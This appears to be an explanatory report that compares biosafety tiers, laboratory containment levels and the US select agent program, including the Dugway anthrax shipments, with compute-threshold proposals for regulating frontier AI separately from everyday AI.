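# Biosafety Tiers and the Split Between Everyday and Catastrophic AI Regulation

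## What risk tiers are and why AI regulation might be split in two

Biosafety consists of the rules, equipment and working habits that keep dangerous organisms inside the laboratories that study them. Since the mid-1970s, scientists and regulators have divided work with microbes and toxins into a few classes according to the harm it could do, and each class has its own precautions. More recently, lawmakers and AI companies have begun to sort AI models in a comparable way. Several laws and proposals attach special duties to the most capable models, for fear that they could contribute to a weapon or a large cyberattack, and leave the AI that most people encounter in daily life to ordinary law. Biology's fifty years of experience with such boundaries, some of which failed, gives some idea of how a boundary between AI models might work.

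A tier is a class of hazards that all receive the same set of controls. Every tier needs a trigger, the test that puts something in the class. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, proposed four tiers for experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different sources. Minimal-risk work called for laboratory coats and a ban on eating in the laboratory, while high-risk work called for air locks, lower air pressure than in the rooms outside, and a shower for everyone who left. The trigger was a judgement about where the DNA came from, whether the species involved exchange genes in nature, and whether the result might cause disease more readily. The group also listed a few experiments that it thought no laboratory should do yet.

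That statement came out of a February 1975 meeting at Asilomar, in California, which led the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of biomedical research, to issue guidelines in 1976, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia. Statutes came later, usually after a scare. In 1995 police arrested a microbiologist who had lied about why he was buying plague bacteria. Congress responded in 1996 by ordering a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins whose transfer the government would control, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's history. After the anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people, a 2002 act tightened the controls and gave the Department of Agriculture a role. In 2012 the government added a top tier to the select agent list and adopted a policy on dual-use research, meaning research meant to do good whose results could also cause harm.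 The White House replaced the latest version of the dual-use policy in July 2026, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the federal health department's preparedness office. A month later NIH published a draft that would retire the 1976 guidelines.

### Why regulators use tiers

Inspectors are scarce. In its toolkit for enforcement agencies, the OECD advises governments to inspect in proportion to risk, and tiers are the simplest way to do so. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates 63 agents and toxins. In 2024 it had 230 registered organisations and made 196 inspections. It could hardly give the same attention to every laboratory in the country that grows bacteria.

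The same scarcity affects where regulators draw the line. Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When risk-based regulation aims low*, worked with the environmental regulators of Britain and Ireland and concluded that "low risk" in practice means "low priority". An agency may label only as many risks "high" as it has the staff to manage, and its divisions may talk up their own risks to win funding. So the size of a top tier depends partly on the agency's budget, not just on how dangerous the risks are.

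Tiers also reduce the regulatory burden on people who pose little risk. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13546* (2010) called for a top tier of select agents, partly out of concern that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage legitimate research. It also told officials to consider shortening the list. The same reasoning is common outside biology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, gives the example of US businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue, which are exempt from certain federal record-keeping requirements.

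Rules with clear boundaries are also predictable, because people can tell in advance whether a rule applies to them. *Problems with Rules* (Sunstein, 1995) counts among the main advantages of rules that they let people who disagree about much else agree on what the law is. It also takes seriously the complaint that rules are too crude for the variety of human affairs. California's legislature favored clear boundaries in SB 53, its 2025 law on advanced AI. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI legislation, a state department must review the law's definitions every year. The department must aim for tests that are simple, that developers can apply before training starts, and that outsiders can verify, though a test can meet all these criteria and still measure danger poorly.

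### Kinds of trigger

Regulators have used, or proposed, at least six kinds of trigger:

- A list: the select agent rules apply to the 63 named agents and toxins, among them the anthrax bacterium and ricin.
- A quantity: Berg and colleagues wanted scientists to put off growing more than 10 litres of culture when the recombinant DNA could make a harmful product.
- A capability: SB 53 requires large AI developers to define thresholds for deciding whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk.
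- A funding source: the draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover research that NIH supports, plus any other research at an institution that takes NIH money.
- The size of the actor: a US bank with $250 billion or more in assets gets closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve.
- An expected consequence: the July 2026 policy on high-risk biology looks to what a piece of research could lead to, where earlier policies relied on a limited list of pathogens, as Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains.

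A law can combine thresholds. SB 53 covers a developer based on the computing power used to train its model, and adds heavier duties if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

Most AI law now depends on that quantity, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in training a model. It is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros, and counts any later training that the developer applies to a finished model. Ten thousand chips that each performed 10^15 operations a second would need to run continuously for about 116 days to reach that threshold. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25, and a model above it is legally presumed to pose "systemic risk".

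Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is an appealing measure because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before it begins. But compute is only a proxy for abilities that are harder to measure, and experts disagree about how good a proxy it is. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that some researchers favour compute thresholds if regulators implement them well, some reject them as poor proxies for risk, and others would accept them only in combination with more direct measures.

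### How a boundary goes wrong

A boundary between risk tiers can miss something dangerous or catch something harmless. Some of these errors are unavoidable because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out, most risks vary continuously, while a threshold is a single point. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. For example, a lower compute threshold would catch more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. Reducing both errors at once requires a trigger that tracks danger more closely.

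The right balance between missed hazards and false alarms depends on how much harm each does. If a missed hazard could start an epidemic, a regulator should accept many false alarms, even though they lead to abandoned research and waste inspectors' time. Berg and colleagues dealt with this problem by starting with strict protections, which they expected to adjust as methods improved and assessments of the risk changed. They thought many of the hazards might turn out smaller than people feared.

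Boundaries produce these errors by three routes, and it helps to keep the routes apart because they call for different repairs.

Sometimes a threshold between tiers is wrong from the start because the people who set it misjudged the hazard or chose a measure that leaves part of it out. Training compute may be an example. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing thresholds and finds that none attaches any duty to inference, the computing a model does after training to answer questions or carry out tasks. A developer can therefore improve a model's results by letting it compute longer on each problem, without raising the total that the law counts. The remedy is to change what triggers the duties.

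Other thresholds start out sensible and go out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) contrasts the EU's fixed threshold with the training compute of leading systems, which has doubled about every six months. At that pace, the largest training runs grow 64-fold in three years, and a threshold meant for a few exceptional models ends up covering many ordinary ones. Conversely, if developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing, dangerous models will start to appear below the threshold. The usual remedy is regular review. The Federal Select Agent Program reviews its list at least every two years, and California's yearly review must produce its first recommendations by January 1, 2027. The EU's act allows officials to update its threshold but has no formula for adjusting it automatically.

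The remaining route is gaming, in which someone arranges to fall on the easier side of the line while the hazard stays the same. Crossing the line by reducing the hazard is not gaming, and is often what the line is meant to encourage. The Asilomar scientists hoped that researchers would make their experiments safer by switching to weakened bacteria that could not survive outdoors, and they were willing to relax the physical precautions in return. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* raises concerns about AI cases in which the hazard would remain. A developer might train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, and so pass on abilities without most of the computing that produced them. Or it might split a training run across operations that report separately. The regimes that the paper examines rely on developers' self-reported figures, and none has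 an independent technical means of checking them.

Careful drafting closes some of these routes. SB 53, for example, counts affiliates' revenue, so a large company cannot escape the heavier duties by housing its models in a small subsidiary. Closing the others requires verification, which takes up the inspectors' time that tiers are meant to save.

### Two tracks for AI

A two-track regime would split AI regulation into two sets of rules. The catastrophic track would cover frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) and harms on the scale of mass casualties or billions of dollars. The everyday track would leave widely used AI to consumer, employment, privacy, tort and criminal law, which legislators would amend where they found gaps. Several sources have proposed versions of this split, including Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which argues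 that the two kinds of AI need "different regulatory regimes".

AI regulation might be split in two because everyday and catastrophic risks require different expertise and differ in how easily harm can be remedied. Judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes classified knowledge and specialist testers, and a failure could be irreversible. Consumer agencies and courts already have the skills to judge whether a chatbot misled a customer, and a court can often order compensation. A single regime for both would risk burdening chatbots with precautions designed for weapons, or handling weapons risks through a process designed for consumer complaints.

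The catastrophic track applies only when the model is a frontier model and the feared harm is catastrophic. A model below the compute threshold stays on the everyday track even if it could contribute to a mass-casualty attack. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

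Harm that falls short of catastrophe stays on the everyday track too, no matter how capable the model involved. The legal threshold for catastrophe is usually high. In California, a single incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion. Courts have long experience with much of the harm below that threshold, such as fatal accidents and defective products. Mid-tier harm is more difficult because it is serious but falls short of the legal definition of catastrophe, and it is too large, diffuse or fast for case-by-case enforcement to handle well.

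Suppose a criminal group uses AI to steal $300 each from a million people. The total, $300 million, is less than a third of California's threshold, and each theft is arguably a separate incident, so the losses might never be added together under the law. Few victims would hire a lawyer over $300, and the group may have moved on to another million people by the time a prosecutor has built one case.

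Black and Baldwin describe the same pattern in water pollution. A small farm that washes down its milking parlour puts a little effluent into a river, and an inspector who assesses farms one at a time will correctly rate each one as very low risk. But thousands of farms doing this can ruin the river. To notice the problem, the regulator has to assess the practice across all the farms.

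## Biosafety levels: matching laboratory containment to risk

Before each laboratory experiment begins, someone judges what could go wrong and chooses precautions, usually by picking one of four biosafety levels (BSLs). US laboratories take the levels from a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH have published since 1984. Its sixth edition came out in 2020. The AI company Anthropic later modelled its AI safety levels on the BSLs.

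### Four packages of precautions

Each level combines working practices, safety equipment and laboratory design. Each also includes everything in the level below, so the table shows only what a level adds. The table follows *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), a review of the new edition by a committee of ABSA International, the biosafety profession's association.

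| Level | Suitable for | Main precautions it adds |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-known organisms that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults | Gloves, hand-washing, no eating or drinking, decontamination of waste |
| BSL-2 | Agents that cause human disease and pose a moderate risk | Limited access, an occupational health programme, enclosed cabinets for work that may splash or release droplets |
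| BSL-3 | Agents that may cause serious or lethal disease when someone inhales them | Cabinets for all open work with live agents, two self-closing doors in a row, air that flows into the laboratory |
| BSL-4 | Agents that are frequently fatal and have no vaccine or treatment | Full-body suits with their own air supply, airlocks, a sealed room, a shower on leaving |

A biosafety level combines safeguards against different failures. A biosafety cabinet, an enclosed workbench with its own airflow, protects the person working at it. Inward airflow through the room protects people elsewhere in the building if something gets out of the cabinet. Both depend on how people work. *Biological Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the manual's 2009 edition, ranks carelessness as the most serious concern because it can undo any safeguard. The chapter cites experiments in which running one laboratory device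 at settings a hurried worker might choose released about 200 times as much airborne material as using it carefully.

### Why a microbe has no level of its own

Scientists also rank microbes in risk groups numbered 1 to 4, a scale separate from the biosafety levels. In NIH's version, group 1 agents do not cause disease in healthy adults. Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease, for which treatments may exist, and they threaten the infected person more than the community. Group 4 agents threaten both, and there is usually no treatment.

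An agent's risk group can differ from the biosafety level it requires, so a group 3 agent does not always belong in a BSL-3 laboratory. NIH describes the two scales as "related but not equivalent" in its August 2026 draft policy. A risk group describes the agent's biology, while the right level also depends on what researchers plan to do with it. Large volumes, infected animals or procedures that create airborne droplets may justify a higher level, and a weakened strain may justify a lower one. For example, according to ABSA International, the manual's sixth edition recommends BSL-3 for most handling of samples contaminated with *Burkholderia pseudomallei*, the bacterium that causes melioidosis, but BSL-2 for starting cultures from patient samples that might contain it.

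The choice of biosafety level depends on a judgement about the experiment. This is more precise than relying on a list of microbes, but harder for an outsider to check.

The sixth edition breaks the judgement into six steps. Laboratory staff first identify the hazards of the agent, such as how it infects people and how severe the disease is, and then the hazards of the planned procedures. They then choose a biosafety level and any extra precautions. Before work starts, they review those choices with a biosafety professional and the institution's committee. During the work, they check that staff remain proficient and that the safety equipment functions. They also revisit the assessment regularly and change the controls where necessary. A level that was right at the start can become wrong as research progresses. *Biological Risk Assessment* notes that several investigators found engineered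 microbes to be more virulent than they had expected.

Choosing too high a level is also a mistake. According to the same chapter, precautions stricter than the risk justifies add expense and little safety, and the burden may lead people to get around safeguards they do need. Overestimating risk can therefore make a laboratory less safe as well as slower. When information is missing, though, the chapter advises laboratories to consider additional safeguards until they know more.

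### Who decides, and what makes the decision binding

The principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project, makes the first assessment and proposes precautions. An institutional biosafety committee, the research institution's own review body, then decides whether the proposal is adequate. These committees originated in NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA. They know the building and the staff, but they have a conflict of interest because they belong to the institution whose projects they review. A committee currently needs NIH's approval before it lowers the containment level for any project under the guidelines, according to a comparison table from NIH (2026).

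CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* has no legal force of its own. Its foreword describes it as an advisory document that is "not intended to be a regulatory document", while recognising that some people use it as one. Binding requirements come from funding conditions and other laws. An institution that receives NIH money for recombinant DNA research must follow NIH's guidelines in all such research, whoever pays for it. Federal law separately controls the pathogens on the select agent list.

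Many other institutions follow the guidelines voluntarily, but they can stop. Under NIH's rules alone, a private company that takes no NIH money could genetically modify an ordinary pathogen without committee approval, while an NIH-funded university would need it. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, warns that AI may increase the number of hobbyists, new entrants and under-resourced laboratories that work with dangerous materials at the margins of standard protocols.

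Even where the guidelines apply, the people who assess a project have a lot of discretion. Similar discretion was at issue in the dispute over the biosafety level at which scientists in Wuhan handled bat coronaviruses.

### One virus at several levels

The manual had no entry for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, when it appeared, and hospitals needed to test patients for it within weeks. CDC's interim guidance of early 2020 allowed laboratories to do routine diagnostic testing of patient samples at BSL-2 but required BSL-3 for growing the virus in culture. In February 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) also separated work that multiplies the virus from work that does not.

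The reasoning follows from the assessment steps. The agent was the same in both cases, but a culture contains far more live virus than a swab, so a spill or a faulty cabinet would expose people to a much larger dose. BSL-3 laboratories are also scarce and expensive, so few hospitals could have tested anyone if every test had needed one.

Both agencies then adjusted their guidance for work that fitted neither category well. During 2020 WHO accepted that staff could run rapid tests near the patient on an open bench, without a cabinet, if a local risk assessment supported it. When public health agencies began to track the virus through sewage, some preparation steps concentrated any virus in the samples. For those steps, CDC advised a BSL-2 laboratory with one-way airflow and BSL-3 precautions, including respiratory protection. Both agencies kept virus culture at BSL-3.

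By then one virus had at least four sets of precautions, and two of them did not correspond to any of the manual's levels.

### Levels between the levels

Laboratories had been improvising like this for years. *Do You Know All the Biosafety Levels?*, from the trade magazine Lab Manager, explains that hazards lie on a spectrum and that a laboratory sometimes needs an in-between level with enhanced practices. Researchers often call one such level "BSL-2+", which usually means a BSL-2 room where people follow some or all BSL-3 practices. The manual has no BSL-2+ level, but its sixth edition says that BSL-2 with BSL-3 practices may be suitable for some strains of *Chlamydia psittaci*, a bacterium that people mostly catch from birds.

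The same thing happens at higher biosafety levels. NIH proposes an occupational health plan and, at minimum, "BSL-3 enhanced" containment for experiments with influenza viruses that carry genes from the 1918 pandemic strain, and with certain other strains.

BSL-2+, a level between BSL-2 and BSL-3, has no fixed definition. The term could describe a laboratory that makes BSL-2 work safer by adding respirators and stricter practices, or one that saves the cost of a specialised building by doing work there that should be done at BSL-3. An outsider would have to read the risk assessment to tell the two apart.

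WHO went further in the fourth edition of its own laboratory manual, also published in 2020, and stopped using the four levels to choose precautions. Every laboratory has to meet a set of core requirements, which WHO considers enough for most work. If a risk assessment shows that these are insufficient, the laboratory adds the heightened control measures that address the particular risk. Maximum containment measures are for the small amount of work with the most serious hazards. A clinic that needs better protection against airborne droplets can therefore buy a biosafety cabinet without paying for the rest of BSL-3.

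This flexibility matters most in countries that cannot afford many high-containment buildings, but it requires more of the people who assess risk. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, favour the risk-based approach but report that it is hard to put into practice because people resist change, do not know the methods and differ in how much risk they tolerate. Under fixed levels, laboratories with different attitudes to risk must still meet the same building requirements, such as those for doors. CDC and NIH kept the four levels in their 2020 edition and put more emphasis on risk assessment within them.

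### Where laboratory infections happen

If tiers work well, little should go wrong in the laboratories with the lightest precautions. Blacksell and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on this. They searched the medical literature and three online sources of incident reports for infections that people caught through laboratory work, and found 94 usable reports covering 309 infections and eight deaths.

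Most of the infections came from agents that rank low on the scale:

| Risk group of the agent | Infections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Group 2 | 251 | 81.2% |
| Group 2 or 3, depending on the country | 12 | 3.9% |
| Group 3 | 39 | 12.6% |
| Group 4 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No group assigned | 4 | 1.3% |

Groups 2 and 3 together account for nearly 98% of the infections. One outbreak of *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning, inflates the figure for group 2. It involved 109 cases among students and staff in teaching and clinical laboratories across 38 US states, and among children who lived with them. Without that outbreak, group 2 still accounts for 142 of the remaining 200 infections, or 71%.

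Most laboratory-acquired infections probably occur in BSL-2 laboratories, since laboratories usually handle group 2 agents at that level, but the review sorted cases by the microbe's risk group and not by the laboratory's biosafety level. It also cannot show that BSL-2 work is more dangerous per person, because far more people work with group 2 agents, in hospitals and classrooms as well as research institutes, and nobody has a reliable count of them. Blacksell and colleagues suggest that this wider exposure, along with a perception that the work carries little risk, may explain why group 2 agents cause most of the infections.

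The severity of the infections does rise with the risk group. Group 2 agents caused 251 infections and four of the eight deaths. Two of the 39 people infected with group 3 agents died, both of plague. Only three people caught a group 4 agent, and one of them died of Ebola.

Procedural errors, including poor training, the wrong protective equipment and mishandled samples, caused 69% of the infections. Better laboratory buildings would have prevented few of these infections.

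Voluntary reporting limits all of these figures. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 cases, which may reflect American reporting more than American safety. When a disease is spreading widely, a laboratory often cannot tell whether an employee caught it at work, and the review found only one laboratory infection with SARS-CoV-2. A 1951 study used a better method, surveying about 5,000 US laboratories, and found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths. Blacksell and colleagues think infections may have become less frequent since then, but they warn that their data could include only a small share of cases. A follow-up, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), extended the search to 2024 and found 712 infections, including 276 in research laboratories and 227 in clinical ones.

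Besides infections among staff, Blacksell and colleagues counted 16 incidents in which a pathogen escaped containment, 12 of them involving group 3 agents. Most caused few or no infections. The main exception was a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, which released *Brucella* bacteria in 2019 after staff used expired disinfectant. It infected 10,528 people, about 34 times as many as all the laboratory infections in the review combined. The only group 4 incident among the 16 was the 2014 discovery of forgotten smallpox vials in cold storage on NIH's campus, which infected nobody.

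### NIH's 2026 draft policy

NIH's current guidelines cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so they apply to a scientist who inserts a harmless gene into a bacterium but may not apply to a colleague who grows a more dangerous natural strain. Basing coverage on the technique made sense in 1976, when the technique was the source of the worry. The draft of August 2026 would base coverage on hazard instead. It would cover laboratory research that poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves natural microbes that cause human disease, genetically modified organisms other than plants, or toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that can spread and cause brain disease).

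Widening the scope would bring in a great deal of routine work, and NIH proposes to manage the load by dividing approval according to risk:

- NIH and the institution's committee would both have to approve work with new or emerging agents that have no risk group or recommended containment level. They would also both decide a first request to lower containment for a group 3 or 4 agent.
- The full committee would approve research on natural group 3 and 4 agents, most work with genetically modified organisms, and requests to lower containment for group 2 agents.
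- A single committee member or a small subgroup could approve work with natural group 2 agents and modified group 1 agents, among other lower-risk categories. NIH does not allow such delegation at present.

Investigators would still make the initial assessment, train and supervise their staff, and report incidents. The need for NIH approval would depend more on uncertainty, or on a request to relax the usual precautions, than on how dangerous the agent is. Under this policy, a laboratory that kept a natural group 4 virus at the recommended containment level would need only its own committee's approval, although other federal rules might apply.

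Natural group 2 agents would get the lightest review, although Blacksell and colleagues found most infections in group 2. The light review is partly justified because NIH's guidelines do not currently cover unmodified microbes, so even a single reviewer would be new. Advance review also does little to prevent procedural errors, which happen after approval. The draft's reporting rules may matter more. Institutions would have to notify NIH within 24 hours of a confirmed or potential laboratory infection at any biosafety level, and send a full report within 30 days. They would also have to publish their incident reports online, including those too minor to report to NIH. A new national centre would collect confidential reports of near misses, which NIH could not use for enforcement unless the incident caused an infection or a release.

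Those rules would fill some of the gaps in the infection data, but only for research at institutions that take NIH money. They would not cover a hospital laboratory that only tests patients' samples, and Dhawan and colleagues found almost as many infections in clinical laboratories as in research ones.

NIH asked commenters whether risk groups remain useful as the starting point for risk assessment, particularly for genetically modified agents, or whether assessors should rely on the manual's biosafety levels. Risk groups work best for a microbe with a known natural history. An organism assembled from several sources may have no obvious parent whose risk group it could inherit. For such organisms, the draft tells assessors to consider the highest risk group among the sources, what each piece of genetic material does, and whether the combination could be more dangerous than its parts.

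Dropping risk groups would be awkward, though, because NIH uses them throughout the draft to decide who must approve what. Biosafety levels are also an odd substitute because they are supposed to be the result of an assessment. An assessor who starts from one has already assumed part of the answer. The manual's minimum levels for particular microbes could serve as a starting point, but they have the same gap because they mostly cover known natural agents and standard procedures.

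Comments closed on October 19, 2026. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, held a public discussion of US biosafety policy on November 5, announced in its *US biosafety policy and regulations* (2026). The timeline in NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative Listening Session 6* (2026) scheduled the final policy for autumn 2026, but there was no sign of it by early December. NIH plans to wait six months after publication before the policy takes effect, so even if it published the policy by the end of the year, laboratories would work under the existing guidelines until the middle of 2027.

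## The select agent list and the live anthrax shipped as inactivated

Unlike the biosafety manual, the select agent list has the force of law. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) notes that no overarching federal law on laboratory safety carries enforceable penalties beyond those of the Federal Select Agent Program. Select agents are therefore the closest US biosafety comes to a strictly enforced top tier.

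The program's best-known failure involved anthrax, which was on the list. For 12 years an Army laboratory shipped live anthrax spores that it had classed as dead, and the rules did not cover dead spores.

### From application to inspection

The 2002 act extended the 1996 transfer controls to possession and use, so a laboratory with plague in its freezer needed permission even if it never shipped any. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* requires the health secretary to maintain the list by regulation. CDC oversees agents that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture oversees those that threaten animals or plants. Some, such as anthrax, fall under both.

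*High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), a Government Accountability Office report, describes how the health secretary chooses human pathogens for the select agent list. The secretary considers what exposure does to people, how the agent spreads and how contagious it is, and whether treatments or vaccines exist. The secretary may add other criteria, but none of the named ones concerns how easily someone could alter a microbe.

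An organisation that wants to hold a listed agent applies to one of the two agencies. It names the agents, the rooms, the planned work and everyone who would have access. It also appoints an employee as the responsible official, who answers for compliance, and it writes plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, which it tests at least once a year. Inspectors visit before the program issues a certificate, which covers only the agents and work it describes. The Federal Select Agent Program approved 960 amendments to existing registrations in 2024, according to its annual report. It also approved seven new applicants that year, one of which had been waiting since 2019.

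The FBI searches its records on each person who would have access, and a clearance lasts three years. The law bars people on several grounds, including a serious criminal conviction and unlawful presence in the country. Of the 18 people the FBI identified as barred in 2024, four appealed and none succeeded.

Registered organisations renew at least every three years, normally after a full inspection, and are inspected at least once more between renewals. They also need approval before they transfer an agent to anyone else. Some inspections are unannounced. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an analysis by Bjork and Sosin of about 2,250 violations, which found that unannounced visits turned up more high-risk violations than scheduled ones.

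An organisation with serious problems can agree to a corrective plan, which the program monitors. Otherwise it has 30 days to fix the problems or risk losing all or part of its registration. The program can also refer a case for fines, or notify the FBI if it suspects a crime.

| Program activity in 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered organisations | 230 |
| Organisations registered for a Tier 1 agent | 119 |
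| People with clearance | 8,902 |
| People refused clearance | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |
| Organisations referred for possible fines | 1 |
| Security matters reported to the FBI | 14 |

Nine of the 14 FBI notifications concerned missing agents, and eight of those resulted from record-keeping problems. The Federal Select Agent Program takes the small number of problems as evidence that most organisations comply. But lenient enforcement would produce similar numbers, so the figures alone are not enough to distinguish the two. For 2025, the program has so far published data on how quickly it issues inspection reports. It issued 164 final reports, 88% of them within its target of 30 business days.

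### Tier 1 and the ways out of the rules

Tier 1 contains the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or economic devastation. It includes the agents that cause anthrax, smallpox, plague and Ebola, and the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease in livestock. Organisations that hold a Tier 1 agent have extra duties, such as writing emergency plans that cover alarm failures and explain how staff would report suspicious activity to the police. About half of all registered organisations hold at least one Tier 1 agent, so the tier narrows inspectors' attention less than its name suggests.

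The rules for a microbe can depend on its strain. The anthrax bacterium is in Tier 1, but its Pasteur strain is on the list outside Tier 1. Researchers can also ask the program to exclude a weakened strain, or a toxin modified to be less potent. If the program agrees, it publishes the decision so that others can use the same strain without registering. In 2024 it received one new request, for a strain of African swine fever virus, and refused it. Such a decision applies to one version of a hazard, much as an AI company may release one model in two versions with different safeguards.

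The regulations also exclude investigators who hold less than a set amount of a toxin, because toxins, unlike bacteria, cannot multiply.

Clinical and diagnostic laboratories can handle patients' samples without registering, since they cannot know what a sample contains until they test it. A laboratory that finds a select agent must report it, then either register, transfer the sample to a registered laboratory or destroy it. This exemption is hard to avoid, but a lot of the exposure happens in these laboratories. Unregistered laboratories made 190 of the 273 reports of releases in 2024, a category that includes any exposure of staff at work. They also accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment afterwards, and none of the 945 fell ill.

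The rules did not cover killed agents either. Scientists often inactivate a pathogen, destroying its ability to cause disease while keeping the features they want to study. Vaccine developers and makers of detection equipment need such material, and people can work with it in an ordinary laboratory. Once a laboratory considered a batch dead, it could send the batch to recipients that had no registration, FBI clearances or high-containment rooms.

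### Live spores from Dugway

A laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army testing site in Utah, produced anthrax spores, irradiated them to kill them, and supplied them for research on detecting biological threats. In May 2015 the Defense Department discovered that some were still alive.

In July a Pentagon review counted 86 outside laboratories that had received live spores. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) gives a final count of 575 shipments to 194 laboratories and contractors between 2004 and 2015. The Army's investigation report, *Dugway Proving Ground Anthrax Shipment AR 15 6*, traces them to 17 lots of spores, which went to all 50 states and nine foreign countries. According to a Defense Department account published by U.S. Forces Korea, reviewers tested 33 supposedly dead batches from Dugway, and bacteria grew from 17 of them. The laboratory's method had therefore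 failed for about half of the batches that remained to test.

Investigators found no one cause that explained the shipments. Inside Defense reported that the July review concluded staff appeared to have followed their protocols correctly, but that the protocols were deficient in radiation dosing, testing for surviving spores and preventing contamination. CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors* describes the failure to detect live spores after irradiation as the crucial misstep.

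The Army's own investigation, finished in December, was harsher on the people involved. It found malfunctions in the irradiation equipment and a "culture of complacency" in which staff did not always follow rules. It also faulted a former commander, Brigadier General William King, who "repeatedly deflected blame", according to PBS's *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax*.

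The two investigations disagree about whether staff followed the rules, though over 12 years both could be partly right. The July finding is more worrying for anyone designing a tier, because it implies that a careful laboratory using the same protocols would also have shipped live spores. Dugway made the spores, killed them, tested them and decided that they no longer counted as a select agent, and no other step in the program was likely to catch a mistake.

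Anderson-Samways and Acharya raise a different possibility, citing a 2015 health department review that described Dugway ignoring internal tests that still showed too much live material. The department suggested that the government consider independent testing, and they guess this was because a laboratory would find an outsider's result harder to ignore.

CDC, which helps run the program, had made a similar mistake a year earlier. In June 2014 its researchers moved anthrax samples they believed to be dead out of a high-containment laboratory and into a lower-level one, where colleagues wanted to test detection equipment. Up to 70 staff may have been exposed. CDC attributed the incident mainly to the lack of a written plan approved by senior staff. That December, CDC scientists mixed up two sets of Ebola samples and sent the live set out of a BSL-4 laboratory.

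Nobody is known to have been infected at Dugway or CDC. But in China in 2004, two researchers were exposed to incompletely inactivated samples of the SARS virus. They passed the disease to others, and one person died.

### GAO's count of inactivation failures

After Dugway, Congress asked GAO how often inactivation fails. The program first told GAO of 10 incidents between 2003 and 2015. GAO searched the program's own database and found 11 more.

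The program had overlooked them because its reporting form had no place to record that inactivation had failed. Neither the regulations nor the main federal guidance defined inactivation, so researchers could reasonably disagree about what to report. Laboratories were not federally required to report failures with pathogens that were neither select agents nor genetically modified. GAO found one such case, involving tuberculosis bacteria, that only the laboratory knew about.

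Just over half of the 21 incidents happened in federal laboratories, and eight involved anthrax, whose spores are unusually hard to kill. In six cases, researchers had used a flawed protocol or one they had not tested in their own laboratory. The count is a poor measure of how common failure is, because GAO treats Dugway's 12 years of shipments as one incident and nobody knows how many times laboratories inactivate pathogens each year.

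GAO also found that the program enforced its rules unevenly. The program referred inactivation failures at various laboratories for further investigation, but not the two at CDC in 2014. An agreement between the two departments required consistent handling, yet the program had no written criteria for when to refer a case. GAO called the wider oversight of high-containment laboratories fragmented and "self-policing". A year later, GAO still reported a lack of independent oversight of the program, according to The Scientist's *Report Security Lapses in Handling of Deadly Pathogens*.

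The program had proposed new regulations in January 2016, and by 2018 they defined a "validated inactivation" procedure as one that makes the agent non-viable and whose effectiveness the laboratory can confirm with data from viability tests. A laboratory that wants to exempt material from the rules now needs evidence that its method works, though the definition does not require anyone else to produce that evidence.

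By March 2018 the Defense Department had carried out 18 of 35 recommendations from the Army's investigation and was working on the rest, but GAO found that the department had no way to measure whether the changes were making laboratories safer.

### What the list costs and achieves

Anderson-Samways and Acharya make the most detailed case that the program reduces risk. They point out that it suspended or revoked 10 registrations between 2003 and 2016, when about 300 organisations were registered, and say it had prevented about 10 hazardous experiments by late 2021.

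Researchers need special approval for a few kinds of experiment with select agents, such as making one resistant to a drug if this could make the disease harder to control. Between 2014 and 2021, CDC received 113 requests about experiments that might need this approval. It judged that 20 did and denied eight. The denials are better evidence than the suspensions, because in each case a reviewer stopped a particular experiment that could have compromised disease control in people. But the requests came from just nine organisations, 3% of those registered, so this part of the program affects little research.

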